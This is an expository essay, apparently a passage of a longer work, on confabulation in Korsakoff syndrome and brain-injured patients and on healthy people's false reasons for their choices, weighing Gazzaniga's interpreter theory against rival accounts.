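People with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory loss that follows a shortage of thiamine (vitamin B1), may hold beliefs that stopped being true decades ago, whereas most patients who deny that they are paralysed hold a belief that was true until their stroke. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man known as C, whom a neighbour found collapsed one August in the early 2000s. C told doctors that he was 42, that it was December 1976, that Richard Nixon was President of the United States and that Margaret Thatcher was Prime Minister of Britain, though neither held office in 1976.

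C gave wrong answers to questions about the date, the government and his own life. These answers are confabulations, but he wasn't giving a reason for anything he had done, so patients like him support Gazzaniga's idea of a separate explaining system at most indirectly.

### Cause and memory loss

Most people with Korsakoff syndrome have drunk heavily and eaten badly for many years. Kopelman notes that thiamine deficiency can also follow self-starvation, persistent vomiting in pregnancy or cancer of the digestive system. The deficiency first causes an acute illness, Wernicke's encephalopathy, whose symptoms are confusion, unsteady walking and abnormal eye movements. Doctors treat it with high doses of thiamine, but they often miss it, and some patients are left with a lasting memory disorder.

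Brain scans typically show shrinkage in the thalami, which lie deep in the brain and relay signals, and in the mammillary bodies, two small structures on the brain's underside. The frontal lobes have often shrunk too.

Patients with Korsakoff syndrome have great trouble learning anything new. They also lose much of what they knew before the illness, often going back 25 years or more, with the greatest loss from the most recent years. C got full marks for facts about his childhood and none for facts about his recent life. Other abilities can survive well. One retired schoolteacher had an IQ of 129 but a memory score of 69, on scales where the average is 100.

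The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff had noticed this contrast by 1889. According to *Disorders of memory*, a review, he wrote that his patients "reason about everything perfectly well, draw correct deductions from given premises" and play chess. He also noticed that they had particular trouble with the order of events. A patient who reasons well from badly wrong memories will still reach wrong conclusions.

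### Two kinds of confabulation

Many patients confabulate freely only in the early phase. Kopelman describes a receptionist who confabulated profusely on entering hospital but had stopped within a month. More often, patients take between nine months and three years to stop. C was still confabulating when he left for a care home after about 12 weeks, which Kopelman attributes to the marked shrinkage of his frontal lobes.

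Early confabulation in Korsakoff syndrome is mostly spontaneous, meaning that patients produce false memories unprompted. The kind that lasts is mostly provoked, appearing when somebody questions patients or tests their memory. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer made a similar distinction in 1901 between spontaneous confabulation, with its dream-like ideas, and "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient seems to cover up a gap in memory.

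Kopelman introduced the modern terms "provoked" and "spontaneous" confabulation in 1987. He had people with Korsakoff syndrome or Alzheimer-type dementia recall a story, and compared their mistakes with those of healthy people who recalled it after a long delay. According to *Confabulation Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry*, a Psychiatric Times article, the mistakes were similar. Kopelman concluded that provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a weak memory. He suggested that spontaneous confabulation may require frontal damage as well as memory loss.

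If he is right about provoked confabulation, we can learn little from it about an interpreter, since anyone retelling a half-forgotten story will add things that weren't there. His view would also explain how patients can go on confabulating for years after the dramatic phase has ended. In *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, 42 people with long-standing Korsakoff syndrome gave more false answers in an interview than healthy people did, mostly about events in their own lives.

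Interviews can only pick up the confabulations that their questions provoke, so Rensen and others devised the Nijmegen-Venray Confabulation List, on which caregivers rate how a patient confabulates in daily life. *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools*, a systematic review, reports that the list separated people with Korsakoff syndrome from other people with alcohol problems better than two older tests did. Pairs of caregivers mostly agreed in their ratings, although only moderately about provoked confabulation in the Korsakoff group. But the caregivers knew each patient's diagnosis, and those who expected false stories from a patient may have been quicker to notice them.

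### Patients who act on false memories

Much of the research on severe confabulation is about people who don't have Korsakoff syndrome. Typically, they have had a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in a blood vessel) on the anterior communicating artery, which joins the two main arteries at the front of the brain. Others have had head injuries or brain infections. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) reports an influential experiment on both kinds of confabulation. Only one of its 16 patients had Korsakoff syndrome, and he did not confabulate spontaneously.

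All 16 patients had severe memory loss. Schnider and colleagues counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a false memory, for example by packing a suitcase to go and give a speech to parliament. Six patients met this standard. To measure provoked confabulation, the researchers read out a list of words and counted the wrong words the patients added when recalling it.

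Two of the six spontaneous confabulators added no more wrong words than healthy people, and three of the five patients who added the most had never acted on a false memory. Schnider and colleagues interpret this double dissociation as evidence of two separate disorders rather than a mild and a severe form of one.

This conclusion depends on measuring provoked confabulation by the number of wrong words patients added on a memory test. One of the two exceptions, a 58-year-old woman with a burst aneurysm, added none, yet she confabulated freely in conversation about her plans for the day and the rooms she thought she had in the building. A more natural measure, such as the number of false answers to questions about her week, might well have shown that she had both kinds of confabulation. The experiment does show that wrong words on a memory test are a poor predictor of who will act on a false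 memory.

### Is it a wish to fill gaps?

Bonhoeffer's notion of embarrassment persists in the popular idea that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory. Schnider and colleagues tested this idea with 30 questions. Half were about people, places and words that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?", so anyone who answered them must have been making something up.

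On average, healthy people answered 0.8 of the 15 fake questions, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. The groups did not differ significantly, and nine of the 15 patients who took the test answered no fake questions. Patients who added more wrong words to the list weren't significantly more likely to answer fake questions.

This is some evidence against Gazzaniga's view as well as Bonhoeffer's. If the left hemisphere constantly tries to make sense of things, and brain damage has left it with few facts, we might expect it to make up an answer about Princess Lolita. But only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, and two of them answered more fake questions than any healthy person did. An urge to fill gaps may contribute to confabulation in some patients, even if not in all.

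The fake questions were also about general knowledge, while patients confabulate mostly about their own lives. Kopelman asked C some questions to which people would normally reply "I don't know". When these concerned his own past, C scored 5 for confabulation, while healthy people averaged 2. On general knowledge, he scored 1 and they averaged 2. That would fit an urge to fill gaps in one's own story, but a patient with frontal damage whom Kopelman counts as non-confabulating also scored 5 on the personal questions.

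### Mistaking earlier for now

Schnider and colleagues had a different explanation, and a clever test for it. Their idea was that spontaneous confabulators have real memories but cannot tell which ones apply to the present. The test goes like this:

1. The patient sees 120 pictures, one at a time, for two seconds each. Eight of them keep coming back, so that each appears six times, and the other 72 appear once. For each picture, the patient says whether it has already appeared in this run.
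2. An hour later, he sees the same pictures again, but a different eight keep coming back. The experimenter tells him to forget the first run and say "yes" only to pictures that have already appeared in the second.

In the first run, the patient can answer correctly from familiarity alone, because every familiar picture is a repeat. In the second, every picture is familiar from an hour ago, so he has to tell whether he has seen it *in this run*. If he says "yes" to a picture's first appearance in the second run, he has probably mistaken a memory from the first run for one from the second.

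The score is the rise in false alarms, F, relative to correct "yes" answers, H:

F₂/H₂ − F₁/H₁

For example, if a patient correctly spots 30 repeats in each run but his false alarms rise from 3 to 18, his score is 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. The subtraction keeps someone who says "yes" to almost everything from scoring highly, because he will have many false alarms in both runs.

Every spontaneous confabulator who took the test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy person. The other patients with memory loss did no worse than the healthy people. In the first run, the spontaneous confabulators did about as well as the other patients, and some scored in the normal range, so their problem was not a failure to store the pictures. Wrong words on the list were not associated with high scores, which supports the view that these errors have another cause.

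These numbers are small, but later work found the same pattern. Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed* summarises a 1999 experiment by Schnider and Radek Ptak with six spontaneous confabulators, 12 other patients with memory loss and 10 healthy people. The spontaneous confabulators failed to suppress memories that were no longer relevant, so they may have had too many memories active rather than too few.

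Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, adds that when a patient's performance on the test recovered, he also stopped confabulating and once again knew where he was. This is better evidence than a comparison between groups because it follows the same person over time, although a healing brain may improve in many ways at once.

Schnider also compared the lesions of 14 patients who had confused past and present for weeks or months. The lesions overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes. Healthy people activate the same region when they do repeated runs of the picture test.

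Pictures that were familiar only from a previous run produced a distinctive signal in their brain waves after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while signs of recognition came at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain labels a memory as out of date before the person knows what the memory is. If the label is missing, the memory feels current, and the patient has no reason to say "I don't know".

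The content of the patients' stories also fits this. Schnider (2003) argues that the stories of spontaneous confabulators always contain elements of true events. For example, C said that he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster, but the marriage had taken place long before.

### Searching and checking

Morris Moscovitch, a Canadian psychologist, thinks confusion about time is a symptom of something deeper. In his chapter *Confabulation*, he objects that some patients invent things that never happened and some get general knowledge wrong, including fairy tales and geography. A misplaced date can't explain a mistake about a fairy tale, because fairy tales have no dates.

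Moscovitch distinguishes two ways of remembering. Sometimes a cue brings back a memory almost automatically, as a song might bring back a party. When no cue is good enough, people have to search, using what they know to narrow down where the memory might be and then checking whether what they find makes sense. Moscovitch argues that confabulating patients search badly and don't properly check what they find. This is the clearest version of the idea that monitoring has failed, because he specifies what patients should check and what they should check it against.

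Gilboa, Moscovitch and others tested this account in 2006 using personal memories and familiar stories, and favoured faulty retrieval and checking as the explanation. However, the objection about general knowledge may not matter much for Korsakoff patients, because in Kopelman's tests C confabulated about events in his life and about where and when he was, but no more than healthy people did about general knowledge.

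The interview Moscovitch prints with HW, whom Bortolotti calls Henry, is a problem for any simple theory of failed checking. When HW said he had four children after four months of marriage, he laughed and added, "Not bad for 4 months!" He agreed that his story sounded a little strange, but when the interviewer asked if he really believed he had been married for four months, he said yes. He had evidently noticed the contradiction but kept the belief, so the check seems to have worked only in part.

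The two accounts may describe different patients, or different checks in the same brain. Schnider reports that healthy people produce a signal when they recognise that a picture only resembles one they saw earlier, a task that Gilboa's group used. This signal occurs at about the same time as the one from his reality filter, but has the opposite polarity. Judging whether a memory is accurate and judging whether it applies now may therefore be separate processes.

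### Confused sources and comforting memories

People can also mistake the source of a memory. They may remember an event correctly but forget that they only imagined it, heard about it or saw it on television. HW once mistook Moscovitch for an insurance salesman after they talked about a friend of his who was one. In another case Moscovitch cites, a painting of the sea in the examiner's office prompted a patient to tell a long story about his life as a sailor.

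According to Discover, the British neuroscientists Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice studied three patients who began to confabulate after an aneurysm burst on the anterior communicating artery. They argue that confusion about time is only part of the problem, and that the patients also have trouble with reality monitoring, or telling real events from imagined ones. Schnider replies that ordinary tests of memory for sources don't predict who will act on false memories. He thinks his filter could explain the same errors, because patients will later remember a passing thought as a real event if it wasn't labeled as a fantasy. This is plausible, but it means that a patient who confuses imagination with reality fits both theories.

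Motivational accounts instead try to explain why a patient comes up with one false memory rather than another. Aikaterini Fotopoulou noticed that confabulations tend to be more pleasant than reality. She and others propose that people with memory loss are biased towards recalling good things. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports that pleasant feelings did not affect Schnider's filter. That doesn't refute Fotopoulou's proposal, because the bias could affect which memories come to mind rather than how they are filtered.

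But not all confabulations are comforting. A 45-year-old man in the 1996 study went to a doctor because he was deeply worried that he might not get leave from military duties the next day. In such cases, habit seems to explain the content better than hope does. Moscovitch adds that most confabulating patients with brain injuries are so indifferent to their condition that it's hard to believe they are defending themselves against anything.

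### What the patient is explaining

Most of these false statements are not explanations. C, for example, was giving the date when he said that it was 1976. Primary confabulations like this one would need a cause even if the brain had no explaining system. Schnider's filter theory and Moscovitch's faulty-search theory each propose a cause, and neither involves a system that makes up reasons.

Secondary confabulations are closer to what Gazzaniga had in mind. C told his doctors that he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated. His brother actually visited every week, and C forgot the visits. Emigration is a sensible guess from someone who remembers his brother but no recent visits. It is a false explanation of a false belief, though, whereas P.S.'s story about the chicken shed started from a real shovel.

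General reasoning can account for C's remark, because he was reasoning about his brother much as anyone might about a friend who had stopped calling. HW's explanations are harder to attribute to normal reasoning. After the adoption story, he claimed to have had an earlier marriage two years before. When the interviewer asked if he was Catholic, he said yes, and that the earlier marriage had been invalid. Moscovitch considers some secondary confabulations too far-fetched to be ordinary reactions to conflicting beliefs. HW probably had both bad information and a weakened sense of what was too implausible to say. A dedicated interpreter could also have produced his answers, but they can be explained without one.

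The location of the damage gives little support to Gazzaniga's theory. If an interpreter in the left hemisphere produced confabulations, damage to it should make them rarer. In Korsakoff patients, damage to the frontal lobes makes confabulations more common, so the damaged part was more likely suppressing false statements than creating them. An undamaged interpreter may still be working from faulty memories, but in that case these patients provide no evidence that it is separate from general reasoning.

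The clearest link between false memory and action comes from the 58-year-old woman with the burst aneurysm. One morning she packed her suitcase and went to say goodbye to a nurse. She explained that she had to look after her little boy, who hadn't been fed yet, though all her children were adults.

If she packed because she believed that her son was hungry, she reported the cause of her action correctly, even though the belief was false. The case of P.S. is almost the reverse, since he was right about the shovel and the chicken but wrong, or at least silent, about why he had pointed.

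She may instead have felt an urge to leave and found a reason for it afterwards. Schnider writes that such patients "justify their actions with apparently invented stories", which allows for either possibility. On other occasions she did different things and gave different reasons, such as having to watch her children on the terrace, so she could have been fitting the story to the action.

Other cases make it more likely that the belief came first. The man who worried about his military leave also went into a doctor's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt with his friends. It's hard to see why else he would have wanted a telephone. A nurse could have learned more about the woman with the suitcase by telling her that a neighbour had already fed the boy. She should have stayed, or at least hesitated, if she was leaving because of him, but if she only wanted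 to get out, she would probably have come up with another reason to go.

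## Do healthy people explain themselves in the same way?

Split-brain patients, people who deny a paralysis and people with Korsakoff syndrome all have an injured or divided brain. Gazzaniga claims that the interpreter runs in everyone, and that surgery only exposes it by cutting it off from some of the facts. If he is right, people with intact brains should also give confident but false reasons when something affects their behaviour without their realising it.

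Healthy people also sometimes give false reasons for what they do, and psychologists have known this for decades. The source of these false reasons is less clear. They might come from an interpreter or from the guesswork that people use to explain one another's behavior. People who are sometimes wrong about their reasons may also know them at other times.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a fake consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

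Unlike P.S., the shoppers could see the cause of their choice, the position of each pair, but did not know that it mattered. A stocking's weave or sheerness also sounds much more like a reason for choosing it than its position does.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the average share of students who gave the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

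Many of these answers may have been true. If 10% of students say "Tide" without any prompting, then about half of the 20% who said it after learning the word pairs would have said it anyway. The other half left out an important cause, the word pairs, but the experiment can't show which students they were.

People also cited things that had not influenced them. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one. In a 1931 experiment by Maier, people had to find a way to reach two hanging cords at once. Many solved it by making one cord into a pendulum, soon after Maier casually set a cord swinging. Fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless, and all of these people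 said it had helped them.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they were no better than their subjects at judging what influences people. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect.

### What an onlooker would have said

If people guess at their reasons, an outsider who makes the same guesses should give the same reasons, and Nisbett and Wilson report that this happens. For example, Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when others are present. Participants denied that the others had influenced them, and people who had only heard a description of the experiments also thought that the presence of others would make no difference.

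Nisbett and Bellows tested this more precisely. Women read a long file about a job applicant and rated how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she seemed. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They measured each detail's true effect by comparing the average ratings of women who had and hadn't read it. The women then said how much each detail had influenced them, while observers who hadn't read the file guessed how much such a detail would influence their own ratings.

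A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgment | Women's reports and observers' guesses | Women's reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The women were right about intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Everyone knows that good grades make a person look intelligent, so the women could have been right without remembering anything about how they reached their judgment. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

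That standard is a good one, but the experiment is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Each correlation uses only five data points, one for each detail. With so few, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.86 to 0.90. The averages also hide differences between people. If the spilled coffee made some women like the applicant more and others like her less, the average effect would be close to zero, and a woman who correctly reported a large effect on herself would look mistaken.

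Still, the agreement between participants and observers counts against a dedicated interpreter, because the observers were explaining other people's judgments, which takes only general reasoning.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made, whereas the shoppers had chosen the stockings they praised. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

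People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including people who later claimed to have noticed, the figure was at most 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap. In 2026, researchers applied the idea to language models and to annotators, who judge text for AI developers.

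The card trick roughly reverses the test for disconnection, because the cause of the choice stayed the same while the photograph changed. Some people's reasons changed with the photograph. A person who had chosen a blonde woman might say he picked her for her dark hair, which can't have been why. But other people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn. Something about the original choice still influenced their explanations, though they hadn't noticed the swap.

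Independent raters found almost no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the reasons people gave for real choices and for swapped ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reports are the ones we need to argue for. But the reasons averaged only 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, about the length of "she has nice eyes and a kind face". Remarks like that fit almost anyone, so two of them can sound alike even if one comes from memory and the other is made up.

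Some people may also have come to prefer the new face once they were holding it. They would then be right about which face they liked and wrong only about which one they had chosen a few seconds earlier. Johansson and colleagues mention their own unpublished work in which swaps changed people's later choices.

### Do people ever know their own minds directly?

Philosophers have used experiments like these in a wider argument about introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes it as a way of learning about your own current or very recent mental states that other people can't use to learn about your mind.

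Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that we have no direct access to our beliefs and decisions. He thinks we learn about them through mindreading, the same ability we use to work out what other people are thinking. People usually know more about themselves than about others because they have more evidence, including their inner speech and mental images, but they still have to interpret it.

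Split-brain patients matter to his case because they don't seem to notice that they are interpreting. When a patient gets up in response to the hidden command "walk" and says he is going for a Coke, he seems to himself to be reporting a decision. If a guess about yourself can feel just like direct knowledge, a healthy person's sense of knowing his decisions directly is poor evidence that he does.

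The philosophers Alvin Goldman, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich accept that people sometimes interpret themselves and that this is how they confabulate, but they think people also have direct access to their own minds. Nichols and Stich propose a special mechanism for detecting one's own mental states, and Goldman compares the process to perception. On their view, a patient's false report shows only that he relied on self-interpretation, the less reliable method, that time. He may still report his mental states accurately at other times through direct access.

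*Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011) argues that the evidence forces Carruthers's opponents to concede that people sometimes interpret their own thoughts rather than know them directly. Carruthers needs only one method, interpretation, which everyone agrees people use. His opponents need two, and must explain when people use each. They should also explain why people don't notice switching from knowing to guessing. It is fair to ask for these explanations, but needing them doesn't make the opponents' theory false.

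The best defence of introspection is that knowing what you think is different from knowing what caused it. A shopper in the stocking experiment may know directly that she prefers the fourth pair but have to guess why. Even the patient who said he was going for a Coke may have decided to get one after he stood up, in which case he reported a real intention and was wrong only about what had made him stand. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related argument about the stocking experiment, that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about.

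Experiments that compare people's explanations of their own choices with observers' explanations can't easily settle the dispute between Goldman and Carruthers. If people do better than observers, Goldman can credit direct access, and Carruthers can say that the observers couldn't hear the person's silent speech. But experiments can show whether people's reports about causes are accurate, which matters more for Gazzaniga's claim.

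### Was the position of the stockings really the reason?

Newell and Shanks (2014) argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that psychologists have been too quick to accept that people don't know why they make the choices they do. They set four requirements for any test of what people are aware of. The test should be free of outside pressures, such as a wish not to look foolish. It should also cover information that was relevant to the decision, take place during the decision or soon after, and give people the same cues they had when they decided.

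They argue, following earlier critics, that the stocking experiment asked about the wrong thing. Shoppers in the experiment tended to look at the pairs from left to right. Suppose that a shopper compares each new pair with the best one so far. The pairs are identical, so suppose also that each comparison is a toss-up:

- She ends up with the fourth pair if it wins the last comparison, which has a probability of 1/2.
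- She ends up with the first pair only if it wins all three comparisons, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

She is therefore four times as likely to choose the last pair as the first, which is about what Nisbett and Wilson found, even though she never takes position into account. If she says she chose the pair for its quality, she is telling the truth about how she decided. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. The order of her visits affected which apartment she took, but it wasn't her reason for taking it.

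This is a strong objection, but nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs like this. Even if the objection is right, the shoppers still held a false belief, since no pair was better than the others, like the woman who packed her suitcase to look after her little boy.

The objection works less well against other experiments. A student who said "Tide" because of the ocean and the moon was not comparing detergents one by one. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, agree with Newell and Shanks that better tests are needed but consider their scepticism about unconscious processes unwarranted. Sher and Winkielman (2014) also think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. But Newell and Shanks cite several later experiments in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did, which is a good answer to the claim that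 people are *never* better than observers.

### Measuring the weights behind a decision

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug weighs several facts about the patient, and researchers can estimate how much each fact counted. They collect the doctor's decisions about many patients and find the weights that best reproduce them:

decision = w₁ × cholesterol + w₂ × blood pressure + w₃ × age + …

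They then compare these weights with the importance the doctor says he gives each fact. This is a better test than asking shoppers about stockings, because it measures what influenced a single person.

People often seem to be bad at saying how much weight they give each factor in a decision. In a 1972 study that Newell and Shanks review, the correlation between the weights 13 stockbrokers stated and those estimated from their decisions was only 0.34. Part of the problem may be that researchers typically estimate the weights from a long series of decisions but ask the person to state them only once, at the end. Stated and estimated weights may also differ when two factors can stand in for each other. A doctor who treats high blood pressure and excess weight as interchangeable signs of the same problem might use one for some patients and the other for the rest. He would say that both are very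 important, but the weights estimated from his decisions would be moderate.

Lagnado and others (2006) avoided some of these problems by asking people, after every prediction, how much they had relied on each clue. People's answers agreed well with the weights the researchers estimated from their predictions. A separate experiment suggested that answering the questions had not changed how accurate the predictions were, so people were probably not just adjusting their behaviour to match what they said.

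People may also recognise their own way of deciding more easily than they can describe it. Harries and others (2000) had doctors make prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of the estimated weights behind doctors' decisions, one their own and the rest from colleagues, and picked the three that seemed most like them. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A general theory of how doctors prescribe would not explain this, because all the charts came from doctors. They knew something about themselves in particular, though a colleague who had watched one of them prescribe for years might have learned it too.

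People's self-knowledge is still incomplete. In two earlier studies by Reilly and Doherty, people were also good at recognising their own weights, but the weights that the researchers estimated from past decisions almost always predicted new decisions better than the ones people stated. However, when Ikomi and Guion (2000) used structured interviews to draw out flight instructors' methods, 12 of the 19 instructors gave accounts that predicted their judgments better than the estimated weights did.

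### Guiding people back to a choice

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, used a more thorough interview with the swapped photographs. Thirty students each made 15 choices, three of which ended in a swap. In two of the three, the experimenter handed over the wrong face and asked for reasons, as in the original experiment. In the other, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer helped the student recall the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked questions such as what she had looked at first and what happened next, but never why she had chosen that face. The student turned the photograph over after the interview, which lasted between 17 and 45 minutes.

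The students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after a guided interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one. Some of these detections came only after the experimenter had revealed the trick, so some may be lucky guesses. If we count only the students who noticed at once, or who later identified the photograph clearly and without hesitation, the rates are 68% and 19%, a larger gap in relative terms.

The interview helped people notice that something was wrong, but it's hard to say which part of it helped. In the guided trials, students described their choice before they saw the wrong face, while in the other trials they were looking at it as they answered. Going over the real face for half an hour may have fixed it in their memories. The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that he never suggested anything about the faces, and that anyone can check this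 in the recordings.

A student who remembers which face she chose may still not know why she chose it. In the interviews, students described their thoughts in detail. One said he had imagined how a woman would react if he said hello. But the researchers could not independently check whether such thoughts had influenced the choice, so the result is a stronger objection to Johansson and colleagues than to Nisbett and Wilson.

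### When people get their own reasons right

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report reliably on what they are attending to during a task, or attended to just before. They argued that reports become unreliable when a question makes people infer something they never attended to. This fits most of the evidence. People who rated their clues after every prediction had just been thinking about those clues. The shoppers could have described how they compared the stockings, but no single shopper could have observed the effect of position. That effect shows up only when many people choose, or when someone rearranges the stockings and asks again.

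Claims about causes are especially hard to get right because they are partly claims about what would have happened without the cause. A student who said "Tide" never learned what she would have said without the word pairs. She may correctly remember thinking of her mother's laundry, but she can't tell from that memory why she thought of it at that moment.

People are therefore most likely to explain themselves correctly when they consciously weighed the cause, when the question comes soon afterwards, and when it asks what they considered. They can also be right about causes that everyone expects, like the effect of good grades on a judgment of intelligence, though an observer would be right too. They tend to go wrong when few people would suspect the cause, when it worked by bringing a thought to mind, or when misleading evidence about their choice is in front of them. In those cases they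 settle on a plausible reason, much as P.S. did.

Surgery exposes a habit that everyone has, but it also removes one way of getting the answer right. A healthy person who picks a shovel after seeing a snow scene can say that the scene was the reason, because he saw it and remembers it. P.S. could no longer do this, so he could only guess at his reason.

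## Do these conditions reveal one explaining system or several different failures?

Healthy people make up reasons too, so P.S.'s story about the chicken shed alone is weak evidence for a special explaining system. Gazzaniga could still cite the variety of injuries that lead to the same behaviour. After split-brain surgery, P.S. said the shovel he had picked was for cleaning out a chicken shed. After a stroke, Mrs. M. said her arm hadn't moved because she hadn't wanted to point. After losing most of his recent memories, C said his absent brother had emigrated. If one system produced all three answers, the conditions should have more in common than a confident falsehood.

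| | Split-brain explanation | Denial of paralysis | Korsakoff confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | What the hidden picture or command was | Awareness that the limb doesn't move, often along with feeling in it or attention to the left | Recent memories, often for 25 years or more, and the order of events |
| What still works | Speech, reasoning, and sensible choices by either hemisphere | Speech, planning of movements, often reasoning about other things | Reasoning, childhood memories, general knowledge |
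| What kind of claim is false | The reason for an action | The state of the body, sometimes with an excuse for not moving | The date, recent events or present duties, sometimes with a reason added in defence |
| Does correction work? | Probably, but the published anecdotes include no attempt; V.P. gave true reasons once her right hemisphere could speak | Often not, or only for a few hours | Patients may forget the correction, but most stop confabulating freely within three years |
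| Brain areas involved | Corpus callosum | Usually the right hemisphere, including premotor, limbic and attention networks | Thalami and mammillary bodies, often the frontal lobes |

Only split-brain patients typically make their error in the explanation itself. The others start from a false belief about an arm or a date, and some of them then explain it. A theory of a single explaining system therefore has to explain where the false beliefs come from, or leave most of what these patients say to another theory.

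### One interpreter with bad information

Gazzaniga's simplest answer is that the interpreter works normally in all these people but receives incomplete or false information. This fits P.S. very well, and C's remark about his brother too.

Other cases suggest that the behaviour doesn't depend on a divided brain. In his *Introduction* to a book on confabulation, Hirstein (2009) describes a patient whose arm moved because doctors stimulated her cortex. When they asked why, she said that she had felt like stretching. People acting on a hypnotic suggestion may also give some other reason for what they did. These cases support Gazzaniga's view, though an onlooker who didn't know about the stimulation might have explained the arm movement the same way.

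Patients with memory loss are a bigger problem for the interpreter theory. According to Hirstein, many people with damage only towards the back of the memory system, for instance in the hippocampus, freely admit that they can't remember and don't confabulate. They have lost a lot of information but can still speak and reason, so if an interpreter filled every gap, they should confabulate.

Gazzaniga could reply that these patients know their memory is poor, so "I've lost my memory" is the best story available to the interpreter. That seems right, but it means that missing information isn't enough to produce a confabulation. The person must also fail to realise that the information is missing, and the interpreter theory doesn't explain why some patients realise this and others don't.

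Gazzaniga's account has the same gap when applied to denial of paralysis. In Adair's experiment, doctors told people that their arm was weak while a drug suppressed the right hemisphere, and most still did not accept it. Unawareness of paralysis also occurs after strokes in the left hemisphere, where the interpreter is supposed to be, so Gazzaniga would have to show that those strokes had spared the interpreter.

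### A claim and a missing check

Hirstein's 2005 book, *Brain Fiction*, treats patients' failure to realise that something is wrong as central to confabulation. In the first phase of his two-phase theory, damage disrupts a system that supplies knowledge, such as memory, sight or the sense of one's own body. A patient with only this damage would notice the problem and ask for help. A confabulating patient has also lost some of the brain's executive processes, which test and correct what memory and perception deliver.

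His definition of confabulation, an ill-grounded claim made in good faith, follows from the theory. The full definition adds that the person is confident of her claim and should know that it is ill-grounded, meaning that she would not have made it if her checking processes had been working properly. The damaged knowledge system produces the ill-grounded thought, and the damaged check explains why she doesn't know that it is ill-grounded.

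Memory disorders fit the theory best. Patients with frontal damage as well as memory loss tend to confabulate, while those with memory loss alone tend to admit it. Similarly, people with Anton's syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex but insist that they can see. *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, a case report, notes that most people blinded by such damage don't deny it, so losing sight can't be the whole cause of the denial.

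Hirstein suggests that in denial of paralysis, a single injury, for example to the right inferior parietal lobe, can damage the sense of the limb and temporarily disturb the frontal lobes. A temporary disturbance would explain why denial usually fades while the paralysis often remains. Repeated tests showing that patients regained awareness as their frontal functions recovered would be better evidence.

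Split-brain patients are hard to explain by a broken check. Surgeons cut the fibres between the hemispheres but leave the frontal lobes in place, so it isn't obvious why the check would fail. The right hemisphere might do the checking, as Marinsek and colleagues propose, but then split-brain patients should believe many strange things. It is also possible that the check was working. P.S.'s answer about the chicken shed was plausible, and Johansson's healthy volunteers gave similar reasons for choosing faces they had rejected. If a working check would have accepted P.S.'s answer, then P.S. did not confabulate by Hirstein's definition.

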